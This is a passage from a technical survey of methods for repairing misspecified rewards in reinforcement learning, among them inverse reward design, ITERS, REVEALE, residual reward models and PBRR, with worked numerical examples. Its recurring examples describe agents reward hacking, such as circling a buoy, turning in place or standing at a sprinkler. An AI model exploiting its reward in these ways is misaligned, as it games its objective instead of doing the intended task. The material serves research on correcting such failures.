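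A designer can also write a separate reward for each environment. Tuning one reward for all of them is frustrating, because a change that fixes the behaviour in one often breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, had people write a reward for one environment at a time, treated each reward as independent evidence, and multiplied the likelihoods to get a single posterior over the intended reward. They tested this with people recruited online, 30 of whom tuned rewards for a grid world and 60 for a simulated robot arm that had to avoid a vase and a person. On average, writing separate rewards took 51.4 per cent less time and led to 69.8 per cent less regret in new environments, and participants rated it 84.6 per cent higher for ease of use.

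In further grid-world studies, the advantage was greatest when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two types, the trade-offs were easy under either method, and with all five, every environment was as complicated as the whole task. Separate rewards led to less regret whether there were three, five, seven or nine environments, but the time saved was significant only with five. Participants had an easier job than real designers because the researchers showed them the trajectory they should produce. The studies therefore measure how well people can find weights for a behaviour they can already see.

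### Looking for the environments where a reward fails

Designers usually find the environments that expose flaws in their reward by accident, sometimes after release. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes an algorithm that looks for these environments during development. The designer writes a reward for a few environments, and the algorithm forms a posterior over the intended reward. It then searches a large collection of other environments for the one in which a revised reward would be most informative, again measured by expected information gain. The designer sees what the agent does there and revises the reward, and the cycle repeats.

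The search favours environments in which the still plausible rewards lead to different behaviours. Many of those behaviours must be wrong, so the current reward also tends to fail in these environments, although the algorithm doesn't search for failures directly.

He and Dragan applied this to a simulated car that must merge into the left lane of a three-lane motorway, among two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward had six features, including speed, distance from other cars and control effort. There were 274,000 possible development scenes, too many for anyone to check. For each proposal, the algorithm compared 64 randomly drawn scenes under 500 candidate rewards. This required solving about 32,000 planning problems and took four minutes.

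With simulated designers, the method led to lower regret than showing them random scenes or the most crowded ones. Some of the most useful scenes looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with only two other vehicles.

The researchers then recruited 14 robotics experts from their institution. After ten minutes of practice, each expert designed rewards over four rounds, with the next scene chosen by information gain, by crowding or at random. The experts had their own ideas of good driving, so there was no intended reward to compare with, and He and Dragan instead counted violations of seven rules in scenes held back for testing. The rules covered driving too fast or too slowly, harsh steering or acceleration, hitting a car, hitting an obstacle, leaving the road and entering the wrong lane. Rewards designed with information gain caused the fewest violations on average. The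 experts also watched the car in each proposed scene and rated its behaviour from 1 to 7. Their ratings confirmed that information gain was better than crowding at finding scenes where the current reward went wrong.

Several of the worst-rated scenes broke none of the seven rules, and in three of them the car narrowly missed a collision. He and Dragan use these cases to argue against simply searching for rule violations, which they say is common in industry, because a list of rules covers only the faults someone has thought of. The study is small and its participants were colleagues of the researchers, but it did test the method with people who were designing for their own preferences. The method also depends on a simulator whose scenes cover what the car will meet, so it can't propose an icy road if nobody has put ice in the simulator.

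### What the inference takes for granted

Inverse reward design treats the agent's training behaviour as evidence of what the designer wants, even when that behaviour is a failure the designer didn't notice. In the boat race, suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the designer values only the finish (10 for finishing, 0 for the buoy) and that the designer means the reward as written (10 and 1). With β = 1 and a choice between a reward that makes the boat finish and one that makes it circle, a designer who values only the finish would write the second with a probability of about 1 in 22,000, while a designer who also values the buoy would almost certainly write it. The agent therefore becomes nearly sure that the designer wanted the boat to circle. The method would help only if the boat had no chance to circle in training and found the loophole later.

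The failure rate among Booth and colleagues' experts suggests that designers overlook such faults. Active inverse reward design partly addresses this problem by giving the designer only a few rewards to compare. The designer can then inspect the behaviour that each one produces, so Mindermann and colleagues expect the choice to be nearly optimal.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the designer differently, assuming that the written reward is independent of the environment given the intended reward. Under this assumption, the designer has not fitted the reward to any particular map, so an agent could not use the training map to work out which weights to distrust.

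The inference also depends on which alternatives the agent believes the designer considered. In the grass example, going round was evidence because the designer could have written a reward that led the agent across the grass. If the designer never thought of that option, the choice is not evidence, yet the agent still raises its probability that the designer wants the grass avoided from 0.5 to 0.89. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) classifies errors of this kind and finds that their effects differ considerably, with some neither helping nor harming on average.

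Somebody also has to set β. If it were 0.1 in the grass example instead of 1, the probability that the designer minds grass would rise only to 0.57. Mindermann and colleagues warn that the agent learns too little from answers if β is too low and infers too much from them if it is too high. No value of β can represent a designer whose mistakes are all biased in the same direction, like the participants in Booth and colleagues' study who rated each state on its own merits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their model of error is simple and propose developing models with systematic biases and testing them on people.

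It is an open question how much such errors matter for methods that infer rewards from human choices. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) argues that no model of human behaviour will ever be entirely correct outside a few very narrow domains. It is therefore useful for a model to be robust to error. For learning from demonstrations, *Misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* defines a model as robust to a given error if a learner using it is still guaranteed to infer a reward close enough to the true one.

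Another approach stays cautious without modelling how the designer came to write a particular reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of plausible rewards, those that correlate sufficiently with the true one, but it needs an assumption about how strong that correlation is. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2026) use Bayesian inference to estimate the objectives that language models acquire in training. They criticise earlier methods for returning a single, overconfident estimate when many rewards fit the same behaviour. Inverse reward design keeps a posterior because of this same ambiguity.

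A posterior can also be overconfident if the true reward is not among the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their method would probably fail if the robot described terrain by its colour values, because no weighted sum of red, green and blue is likely to match what Alice cares about. Mindermann and colleagues deliberately produced such a failure by making the intended reward depend on combinations of features while letting the algorithm consider only simple weighted sums. The algorithm became confident of its answer, but its regret stayed high. When the candidates could include combinations of features, it learned well, even though the questions still showed the designer only simple rewards.

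He and Dragan let designers add a feature at any stage. The algorithm then recalculates its posterior from all the earlier rewards, with the new feature included. This helps once a designer has noticed what is missing, but not when the designer is mistaken about what the agent's actions do. Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that in that case there may be no single reward that suits both the user's model and the agent's.

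Even when every assumption holds, worst-case planning can make an agent too cautious to be useful. Suppose the stream in the earlier example were an unknown material, equally likely to be worth 10 or −10. Crossing it would return 18 or −2, an average of 8, but the cautious robot would still choose the certain return of 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. In Liampas's grids, cautious agents earned much less than the others while the reward was still uncertain, and some tended to stay near the start. A milder rule, which subtracted the variance of the reward from its average, gave the best balance of the four rules he tried.

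Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the agent could resolve its uncertainty by asking the designer more questions. One question about lava could settle its weight in the reward function, but the agent has to know that lava exists before it can ask.

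## Penalising behaviour that a user marks as wrong

A person who watches an agent can often point to what it is doing wrong without knowing which part of the reward function is to blame. Some methods turn such complaints into a correction term, a learned function that the algorithm adds to the written reward. The agent then trains on

R′ = R + F,

where R is the written reward and F is the correction term. Nobody has to list the possible objectives in advance, so a user can object to a hazard such as lava the first time they see the agent mishandle it. Whether the objection has any effect depends on the form and size of F, because some additions leave the best policy exactly as it was.

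### Additions that cannot repair a reward

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied the extra rewards that designers use to speed up learning, and looked for a form that never changes which policy is best. Their answer is potential-based shaping, the safe form of shaping that leaves the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient unchanged. With Φ(s) as the potential of state s, the added term is

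F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

By their theorem, a policy is optimal under R + F if and only if it is optimal under R.

Along an endless trajectory, all the potentials except the first cancel (as long as they stay within fixed bounds):

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

In the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) points out that every policy's expected return from a state s falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

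In the boat race, suppose a designer gives the racing state a potential of 16 and the finished state a potential of 0. This adds 0.95 × 16 − 16 = −0.8 to the reward for each trip round the buoy, reducing it from 1 to 0.2. It also adds −16 to the reward for finishing, reducing it from 10 to −6. Endless circling now returns 0.2/(1 − 0.95) = 4, so it still leads finishing by 10, as it did without the potentials.

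If the designer instead gave the finished state a potential of 12 and the racing state 0, and the run stopped at the finish, finishing would return 10 + 0.95 × 12 = 21.4, more than the 20 from circling. This would correct the boat's behaviour, but only because the run ends before later terms can cancel the 12, so the potential acts as an ordinary bonus for finishing.

Potential-based shaping is useful for a different purpose: a good potential gives the agent a head start. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that this shaping has the same effect on an agent's updates as changing its starting estimates of how good each action is. Klassen notes that the ideal potential would be the best return obtainable from each state, and that a rough guess at it is a sensible choice. In one experiment by Ng and colleagues, an agent crosses a grid to a goal,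 loses 1 point of reward per step and moves in the intended direction about 80 per cent of the time. They estimated the best return as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

If the best policy under the written reward is bad by the designer's own standard, potential-based shaping will only help the agent find that policy sooner. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. This gives a designer who only wants faster learning a reason to avoid other changes, but a term that corrects the reward has to be one of them and so carries that risk.

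### How large a correction must be

Let G_R(π) be the expected return of policy π under the written reward, and G_F(π) its expected discounted total from the correction term. Training on R + F favours a good policy π_g over a bad policy π_b when

G_F(π_g) − G_F(π_b) > G_R(π_b) − G_R(π_g).

The correction must favour the good policy by more than the written reward favours the bad one. For the boat, the written reward favours endless circling by 20 − 10 = 10. A penalty of p for each trip round the buoy adds up to 20p over endless circling, so p must be more than 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.99, p would have to be more than 0.9, which is why cutting the buoy's reward to 0.4, equivalent to a penalty of 0.6, did not work there.

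The inequality also has to hold against every other policy the agent might find, including ones nobody has seen yet. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that they first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward whenever the circle brought it nearer the goal.

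Klassen gives a smaller version with numbers. Each step earns −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and nothing is discounted. A designer who wants faster progress adds 3 for each step towards the goal. One step forward and one step back now earn 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent that repeats this pair for long enough will collect more than it would by reaching the goal. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward, a step back also loses an extra 3. The pair then earns −2, as it did before the designer added the bonus.

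### Human signals as an aid to learning

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone had people provide the extra signal themselves. In their TAMER framework, a trainer watches the agent and gives positive or negative feedback. The program fits a model Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the trainer's feedback on action a in state s, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. The agent doesn't add up predictions over future steps, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer already considers an action's long-term effects.

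TAMER ignores any programmed reward, so the trainer's feedback cannot contradict one. That would avoid a misspecified reward, but it also discards whatever the reward got right. In early tests on Tetris and on Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock back and forth to build up speed for a hill, agents trained by people at first did far better than agents that learned from the programmed reward, but many of the latter overtook them as training went on.

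In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Knox and Stone then tried to get the benefits of both signals. They treated the programmed reward as "flawless by definition" and human feedback as informative but flawed, and compared eight ways of combining the two on Mountain Car. One method adds Ĥ, multiplied by a weight, to the reward. The weight shrinks by 2 per cent after every run, so that the trainer's influence fades and the set of optimal policies stays the same. Another method turns Ĥ into a potential. Several of the eight improved on both the programmed reward alone and TAMER alone.

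Letting the trainer's influence fade is sensible if the reward function is right, but it would undo a repair to one that is wrong. Suppose the trainer's disapproval initially subtracts 1 from the boat's reward for each trip round the buoy, which is enough to make it finish the race. After 35 runs the penalty has fallen to 0.49, below the 0.5 needed for the repair, so circling is the best policy again.

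### How ITERS turns marks into a penalty

*Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that the written reward is right. In its method, ITERS, the user's feedback can contradict the reward, and the resulting penalty grows as the user repeats a complaint instead of fading.

Each round begins with a fixed number of training steps, either 10,000 or 20,000 in the experiments. In the first round the agent learns from the written reward alone. The program then runs the partly trained policy and shows the user the ten trajectories with the highest return under the current reward. These are a sensible place to look for reward hacking, since an agent exploiting the reward will score well.

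The user marks the beginning and end of any segment of behaviour they object to. All segments must be the same length (five or seven steps in the experiments), so the program cuts longer ones and pads shorter ones with random states and actions. It also records each segment's original length.

The user can also explain what is wrong in one of three ways. If a car keeps weaving between lanes, for instance, the user could point to a feature of the state (the car's sideways position), point to the actions (the steering commands), or write a rule (more than two lane changes in the segment) in a simple notation similar to a database query.

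The program generates 10,000 variants of each marked segment. It keeps whatever the user pointed to and randomises everything else, adding a little noise to the important feature if it is continuous. If the user gives a rule, the program generates random segments that satisfy it. Without these variants, a learner that saw one weaving car might attribute the complaint to the car's speed or to a vehicle in the next lane. This extends EXPAND, an earlier method that used explanations in this way for single states.

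The program keeps all the segments in a growing collection, and labels each with the number of rounds in which the user has marked it. Two segments count as the same if they match on the features or actions that the user called important. The collection starts with trajectories from an agent fully trained on the written reward, all labelled 0. If the user later marks similar behaviour, the program raises the labels of these trajectories too. Otherwise the collection would contain the same fault labelled as both acceptable and unacceptable.

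A neural network R_s then learns to predict the label from the segment. In the next round, the agent's reward at step t is

r_t = R(s_t, a_t) − λR_s(the most recent steps up to t),

where λ sets the strength of the correction. The paper prints a plus sign in this formula. Since the labels are positive counts, a plus sign would reward the agent for whatever the user had marked. Gajcin and colleagues describe the term as a penalty that grows with the number of marks, so the minus sign is what the method needs. The rounds continue until the user is satisfied or the program reaches a limit of 30 or 50.

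### A worked example

The simplest test uses a five-by-five grid. The agent must reach a goal and can either step forward or turn 90 degrees clockwise. The written reward gives −1 for a step forward, 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for a turn. The agent therefore learns to turn in place.

Suppose the goal is four steps straight ahead and a run lasts at most 20 steps. Ignoring discounting, walking to the goal returns −4 + 1 = −3, and turning for the whole run returns 0. The correction therefore has to lower the return for turning by more than 3 relative to the return for walking. The user marks four turns in a row, and λ is 0.1. If the network predicts the labels perfectly and the penalty applies from the first turn, the returns are as follows.

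| Rounds in which the user has marked turning | Penalty per turn | Return from turning for 20 steps | Return from walking to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −2 | −3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −4 | −3 |

After one mark the agent still does better by turning, but after the second it does better by walking. The first three turns actually carry no penalty, because there is no run of four to penalise yet, but the remaining 17 would still add up to a penalty of 3.4.

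The user did not have to work out how large the penalty should be. As long as the agent keeps turning, the user marks the turning again in the next round, and the penalty rises by another λ. Once the agent starts walking, the user has nothing left to mark. Counting marks is therefore a way to search for the right penalty in steps of λ.

Even a very large penalty can fail if it covers too little. If the goal is in the opposite corner, eight steps away, walking there returns −8 + 1 = −7. An agent that repeatedly turns three times and then steps forward never makes four turns in a row. It goes round in a small square and never reaches the goal, but it steps forward only five times in 20 actions, so it returns −5. A penalty that applied strictly to four turns in a row would lead the agent to this pattern, whatever the value of λ. The user would have to spot that pattern and mark it as well, which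 they can do only because the method works in rounds.

### Results in three simulated tasks

Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS on this grid, a simulated motorway and a stock-keeping problem. They replaced the human user with a program that marked segments according to a fixed rule. They ran each setting three times with different random seeds and compared the resulting agents with one trained directly on the reward this simulated user would have preferred.

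| Task | Missing from the written reward | What the simulated user marked | Form of explanation | Best λ | Average number of marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | A cost for turning | Four turns in a row | Action | 0.1 | 3 |
| Motorway | A cost for changing lanes | More than two lane changes in five steps | Feature (sideways position) | 2 | 123.33 |
| Stock-keeping | The cost of deliveries | More than five orders in seven days | Rule | 0.5 | 4.34 |

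On the grid, agents trained with λ at 0.1 performed about as well after 50 rounds as the agent trained on the preferred reward. Agents trained with λ at 0.01 or 0.05 had not reached that level by then. The size of the penalty may not fully explain this, since by the arithmetic in the worked example, four marks would be enough at 0.05 and 16 at 0.01.

More surprisingly, agents also learned more slowly with λ at 0.2 than at 0.1. Gajcin and colleagues think a strong correction may discourage good behaviour as well, because every action then carries a large penalty, but they did not test this. An equal penalty on every step would favour walking to the goal, since that ends the run sooner, so the harm would have to come from penalties that are uneven or that disrupt learning in some other way. With three seeds, the slower learning could also be due to chance.

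The motorway has four lanes, and the written reward combines avoiding collisions with keeping to a safe speed. Only the largest λ tried, 2, brought lane changes down to the level of the agent trained on the preferred reward. Values of 0.5 and 1 were too small to reduce them within 50 rounds. The researchers measured success by lane changes because the agents' overall scores under the preferred reward hardly differed, which they attributed to how the rewards were scaled. The result therefore shows that the penalty suppressed the behaviour it targeted, but gives little evidence of whether the car drove better overall.

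In the stock-keeping task, an agent orders goods each day for two weeks to meet random demand averaging 30 items a day. The written reward counts sales, the cost of the goods and a penalty for running short. Agents matched the one trained on the preferred reward within 30 rounds when λ was 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5, and did so fastest at 0.5. At 0.01 they improved on the written reward but fell short of the preferred one. The agent observes only its current stock, so it can't tell how many orders it has placed that week. It can still order less often by waiting until stock runs low and then buying more.

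The best λ ranged from 0.1 to 2 across the three tasks. The researchers found these values by trying several and checking the results against the preferred reward. A real user would not have that reward and would have to judge each value by watching the agents.

### How much work the user does

ITERS needed only a handful of marked trajectories in the grid and stock-keeping tasks, where the unwanted behaviour takes only a few forms. In the motorway task the user made more than 120 marks, so Gajcin and colleagues' conclusion that ITERS needs only a handful does not hold there.

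The type of explanation may have contributed to that number. When the user names the car's sideways position, the program varies the traffic and the speed but keeps the exact sequence of positions. If a car can move only one lane at a time, 90 different sequences of five successive positions on a four-lane road include more than two lane changes. A rule such as "more than two lane changes" would have covered them all. The researchers used only one form of explanation in each task and never ran ITERS without explanations, so their results don't show which form saves the most work or how much work any of them saves.

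The user also has to watch trajectories that they don't mark. They see ten in every round, or 500 over 50 rounds, even if they mark only three of them. A user could stop earlier, but only after watching enough runs to be satisfied that the fault is gone.

The rules have a drawback too, because a user who can write "more than five orders in seven days" has practically written the missing reward term. A designer could add that term by hand, and ITERS would only save them from having to choose its weight. The method is more useful to a user who can point to the steering or to a speed reading but couldn't say exactly where acceptable driving ends.

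### When a penalty becomes a ban

A user who marks a segment as bad doesn't indicate how bad it is. In the stock-keeping task, a real shop owner might consider a sixth order in a week wasteful but still want it if the shop would otherwise lose a large sale. The simulated user marks every week it sees with more than five orders, whatever the reason for the sixth. Each round of marks raises the penalty until such weeks disappear from the trajectories on display. By then the penalty may be so high that the agent gives up the large sale to avoid a sixth order. Users can express this kind of trade-off by comparing two whole trajectories, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues learn their correction term from comparisons.

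ITERS also never lowers a label. If a user marks a harmless segment by mistake, or changes their mind about lane changes, later rounds do not remove the penalty. The simulated user never made mistakes or changed its preferences, so the experiments couldn't measure how much damage a few wrong marks would cause.

Showing only the highest-scoring trajectories reveals faults that raise the score, such as the boat's circling, but it can also miss rare faults. If an agent drives well in most runs and crashes in one out of a hundred, the user might never see a crash, because the crash would lower that run's score. ITERS also needs tasks that divide into separate runs. For continuous tasks, Gajcin and colleagues suggest that the program could show the most unusual parts of the agent's behaviour, which might also reveal some of the rare faults. They also plan a study with real users.

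### The claim to be first

Gajcin and colleagues make too broad a claim when they call ITERS the first approach that uses human feedback to correct a misspecified reward instead of reinforcing a correct one. They give this as their reason for not comparing it with any other method. Five years earlier, Mindermann and colleagues had used a designer's answers to correct a faulty reward with active inverse reward design, which Gajcin and colleagues themselves call similar to their work. In 2021, He and Dragan had designers revise their rewards in response to newly proposed scenes.

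Active inverse reward design requires all the possible components of the reward to be known in advance, and has the designer choose between reward functions. In ITERS, the user marks behaviour instead, so the method can penalise something that the written reward doesn't mention. Its formula was not new, since Knox and Stone had added a weighted model of human feedback to a programmed reward in 2010, although they made the weight fade because they trusted the programmed reward. ITERS is an early method for building a lasting penalty out of marked behaviour.

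The researchers could have compared their method with alternatives as well. On the stock-keeping task, for instance, they could have given active inverse reward design a list of features that included deliveries, and counted how many answers each method needed. They could also have asked people to fix the reward by hand in the same amount of time.

### Explanations from the agent

*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) introduces REVEALE, a method in which the agent explains its reward and a person checks the reasoning, whereas in ITERS the user explains the complaint. REVEALE starts from trajectories that someone has ranked, rather than from a written reward, and maintains a posterior over the rewards that would explain the ranking.

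One of their examples is a self-driving car whose training data always shows dogs crossing the road with a person. The data fits a reward for stopping when people cross with dogs, one for stopping for people or dogs, and one for stopping for any object, even a plastic bag. A car with the first reward might not stop for a dog crossing alone.

To find the error, a tester picks a recorded situation, such as a person crossing with a dog, and asks the program to explain its reward there. The program gives the reward and a score for how much each feature contributed to it. If the dog's score is close to zero, the tester rejects the explanation. The program then draws another reward from the posterior and explains it, and the tester chooses the explanation closer to their own reasoning. The algorithm rules out rewards that conflict with the tester's answers, or penalises them if the reward is a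 neural network, and repeats the test. The tester never has to think of a dog without an owner, because the explanation reveals the problem in a situation already in the data.

For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the simplest explanation is the list of weights. Mahmud and colleagues prove that a single correct explanation from the tester would be enough to determine the reward completely, but a tester who could provide one could also write down the correct reward. Asking the tester to choose between two explanations is more realistic. If the explanations are random, each choice rules out half of the remaining rewards on average, so seven choices would rule out more than 99 per cent. Real explanations aren't random, and the experiments used 64 choices for the simpler rewards and 256 for neural networks.

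The experiments covered five small simulated tasks, including a version of Lavaland in which the training data contained no lava. Agents that used only ranked trajectories averaged a reward of −7.72 in new Lavaland environments. With choices between explanations based on the weights, the average rose to −2.50, the best possible. In the simpler tasks, using more than 128 ranked trajectories did not improve predictions, because the extra ones came from the same kinds of situation.

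An unsuitable form of explanation made performance worse. Saliency maps show how strongly a feature affects the reward but not whether the effect is good or bad. In the task with the dogs, the best possible average was −2.00. Agents that learned from ranked trajectories alone averaged −4.19, while those that also used feedback on saliency maps averaged −15.6. The feedback made it clear that dogs mattered, but not whether agents should avoid them.

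These results are averages over 60 random seeds, so the answers almost certainly came from a program that knew the true reward. A person might find it much harder to judge a list of feature scores than to mark a car that is weaving between lanes. The method can reveal that a hazard such as lava has no weight before the agent meets it, which inverse reward design could not do, but only if someone has already given the agent a feature that detects the hazard. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a robot's explanations for another purpose, to direct people's attention to particular features when the robot requests new demonstrations.

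## Learning a correction from preferences

In ITERS, users can mark bad behaviour but cannot indicate how bad it is. Comparing two whole runs conveys more, because the user weighs everything that happened in one run against everything in the other. In 2025, two research groups published methods that learn a correction term from such comparisons.

### Learning the difference

Both methods start from the same equation. If r is the intended reward, r_w the written reward and g the correction term, then for every transition from state s to state s′ by action a,

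r(s, a, s′) = r_w(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′).

The equation holds for any two rewards, because g is the difference between them. For the simplified boat race, g is −1 for each trip round the buoy and 0 for finishing. An algorithm that learned the whole reward from preferences would also have to learn that finishing is rewarded. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect correcting a reward function to need fewer preferences than learning one from scratch whenever g is simpler than the whole reward function.

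If the written reward contains no useful information, the correction g is at least as hard to learn as the whole reward. The team tested this case by using a randomly initialised neural network as the written reward. The correction had to cancel the network's arbitrary outputs and also supply the entire reward for the task, and the agent did not get close to the best performance even in a small grid. They recommend learning a reward from scratch in such cases.

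The algorithm fits g by putting the sum r_w + g into the Bradley-Terry model and adjusting only g. Answers that the written reward already predicts have little effect, while answers that clearly contradict it change g strongly.

### Residual Reward Models

In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) use this decomposition to train robots. They call the written reward the prior and the correction the residual. Three small neural networks learn to predict the residual from the state, the action and the value of the written reward at that step. In most of the robot-arm tasks, training pauses every 5,000 steps for 50 comparisons between 50-step segments. The program then refits the residual, recalculates the rewards of all stored experience and resumes training.

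The written reward can be a person's rough guess, such as a penalty for the distance between the robot's hand and an object. It can also be code from a language model (GPT-5 in the experiments) or a reward inferred from demonstrations. The program never alters it. In a button-pressing task, the starting reward came from a network trained on demonstrations. Keeping that network fixed and adding a residual led to a success rate of 100 per cent. The more obvious procedure, continuing to train the network on preferences, led to only 20 per cent. The network practically stopped learning when the type of training signal changed.

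Cao and colleagues compared their residual method with PEBBLE, which learns a whole reward from preferences, on eight simulated tasks with ten random seeds each. A program supplied the preferences using the intended reward. The residual method did better with all three kinds of written reward. In two of the tasks, the researchers also trained agents on the written reward alone. These agents succeeded at most 60 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for agents trained with a residual.

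A reasonable written reward also helps when answers are scarce or wrong. When the researchers cut each batch from 50 comparisons to 5, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60 per cent, while the residual method stayed at 85 per cent or more with hand-written and GPT-5 rewards. When they flipped 10 per cent of the answers in the button-pressing task, MRN, which learns the reward from scratch, succeeded 16 per cent of the time, compared with 98.8 per cent for a hand-written reward with a residual. With 15 per cent flipped, the rates fell to 2.3 and 46 per cent.

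The team then ran policies trained in simulation on a real Franka Panda robot arm, without further training.

| Task | Training steps in simulation | Success with PEBBLE (%) | Success with a residual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a cube | 50,000 | 33.3 | 45.0 |
| Reach a cube | 150,000 | 95.0 | 100.0 |
| Push a cube to a goal | 600,000 | 50.0 | 70.0 |
| Push a cube to a goal | 800,000 | 90.0 | 95.0 |
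| Pick up a cube and carry it to a goal | 600,000 | 0.0 | 85.0 |
| Pick up a cube and carry it to a goal | 800,000 | 0.0 | 95.0 |

The written reward mostly shortened training for reaching and pushing, but learning to pick up the cube depended on it. The paper reports 100 physical trials for each figure, but 100 trials cannot produce a rate of 33.3 per cent. All the figures would fit 60 trials.

A program answered the comparisons for these policies too. In one smaller test, five volunteers made a total of 400 comparisons while a simulated robot learned to open a window. The residual method again learned faster than PEBBLE and succeeded more often. The volunteers' answers were not entirely independent, because the screen showed each segment's total reward as a guide for close calls. But most volunteers preferred the lower-scoring segment in some comparisons, because a high-scoring movement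 can look clumsy.

Most of the written rewards in these tests were incomplete but encouraged roughly the right behavior. One of GPT-5's rewards, for example, had only a mild fault. It scores a two-legged robot separately on its speed, posture and height, so a robot that stands still at the right height gets half the maximum score. This slowed learning, but walking still scores highest, so the reward is not misspecified by the return-based definition.

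In a harder test, Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of the hand-written reward, so the robot received more reward for staying away from the object. The robot still learned to press the button every time. Because the residual networks receive the hand-written reward as an input, they could learn to associate low values with the segments the teacher preferred. But in a door-unlocking task, the robot learned more slowly with the reversed reward than with PEBBLE, which had no hand-written reward.

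The residual can also be too small to correct an error, because the networks can change the reward for a step by at most 1. The program shrinks written rewards that vary widely so that the residual can correct them, but this doesn't protect against a large error on a rare transition. If a hack gives a reward of 10 on one step in 1,000 and every other step gives 0, the standard deviation of the written reward is only about 0.3. The rule in the paper's appendix rescales rewards only when the standard deviation exceeds 1, so the residual could reduce the hack's reward to 9 at best.

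### Adding a reference policy

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that the residual method did badly on tasks where the written reward leads to reward hacking. Their clearest example is a grid where an agent should water tomatoes by visiting them. The intended reward counts each tomato once, on the first visit. The written reward also gives the agent credit for standing at a sprinkler, which makes the tomatoes look watered when they are not. An agent trained on the written reward goes to the sprinkler and stays there.

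The residual method compares the agent's own runs with each other. In all of these runs, the agent headed for the sprinkler, and the runs differed mainly in how many of three tomatoes along the way it visited. The preferences between runs therefore raised the reward for those three squares. The agent then stayed in that corner of the grid, so later comparisons never included the tomatoes in the upper half.

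Their own method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), adds a reference policy, a known and acceptable policy that need not be good. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward r_w + g, starting with g = 0.
2. Record k runs of this policy and k runs of the reference policy.
3. Ask which run is better in each of the k² pairs that contain one run of each policy.
4. Refit g from scratch on all the answers so far.

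In the tomato grid, the person now compares a run that ends at the sprinkler with one that waters a few tomatoes elsewhere. That comparison shows directly that the sprinkler is the problem.

### The three-part loss

Different corrections g can fit the same answer equally well. Suppose the written reward gives a hack a return of 10 and a reference run a return of 4, and the person prefers the reference run. Before any correction, the model gives this answer a probability of 1/(1 + e⁶), or about 0.002. Lowering the hack's return by 8 puts the reference run ahead by 2 and raises the probability to 0.88. Lowering the hack's return by 4 and raising the reference run's by 4 has the same effect on the probability.

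The choice matters for runs that nobody has compared yet:

| Run | Intended return | Written return | Hack lowered by 8 | Hack lowered by 4, reference run raised by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | 0 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Reference run | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Untried run | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If the algorithm only lowers the hack's reward, the agent switches to the untried run, which is the best of the three. If it also raises the reference run's reward, the agent learns to copy a mediocre policy.

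PBRR's loss function makes the algorithm lower the hack. Let D⁺ be the pairs that the written reward ranks as the person does, and D⁻ the remaining pairs. With g(τ) as the discounted sum of corrections along trajectory τ, the algorithm minimises

L(g) = L_pref + λ₁ · mean over D⁺ of [g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)²] + λ₂ · mean over D⁻ of g(τ_preferred)².

The preference loss L_pref, the usual sum of −log P over the answers, fits the corrected reward to the person's preferences. (The paper prints it without the minus sign, which would favor the worst fit.) The λ₁ term discourages any correction to runs that the written reward already ranked properly, to preserve what already works. The λ₂ term applies when the person and the written reward disagree, and penalizes any change to the reward of the run the person preferred. In the example, this term is zero if the correction lowers only the hack's reward, and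 16λ₂ if it raises the reference run's reward by 4.

This preference for lowering rewards rests on the assumption that the designer's reward at each transition is either right or too high. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that most of the reward hacking cases collected by DeepMind fit this description. They let both λ terms fade as the number of pairs in D⁺ grows, so that enough answers can raise a reward that was too low.

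When the assumption holds and the reference policy is well placed, repair can be very quick. In one example from the paper, a one-step task has n actions, and the written reward ranks a bad action first and the best action second. A single comparison between the bad action and a better reference action lowers the bad action's reward, and the agent switches to the best action. An algorithm that compared random pairs of actions would need n/2 comparisons on average to include the bad one.

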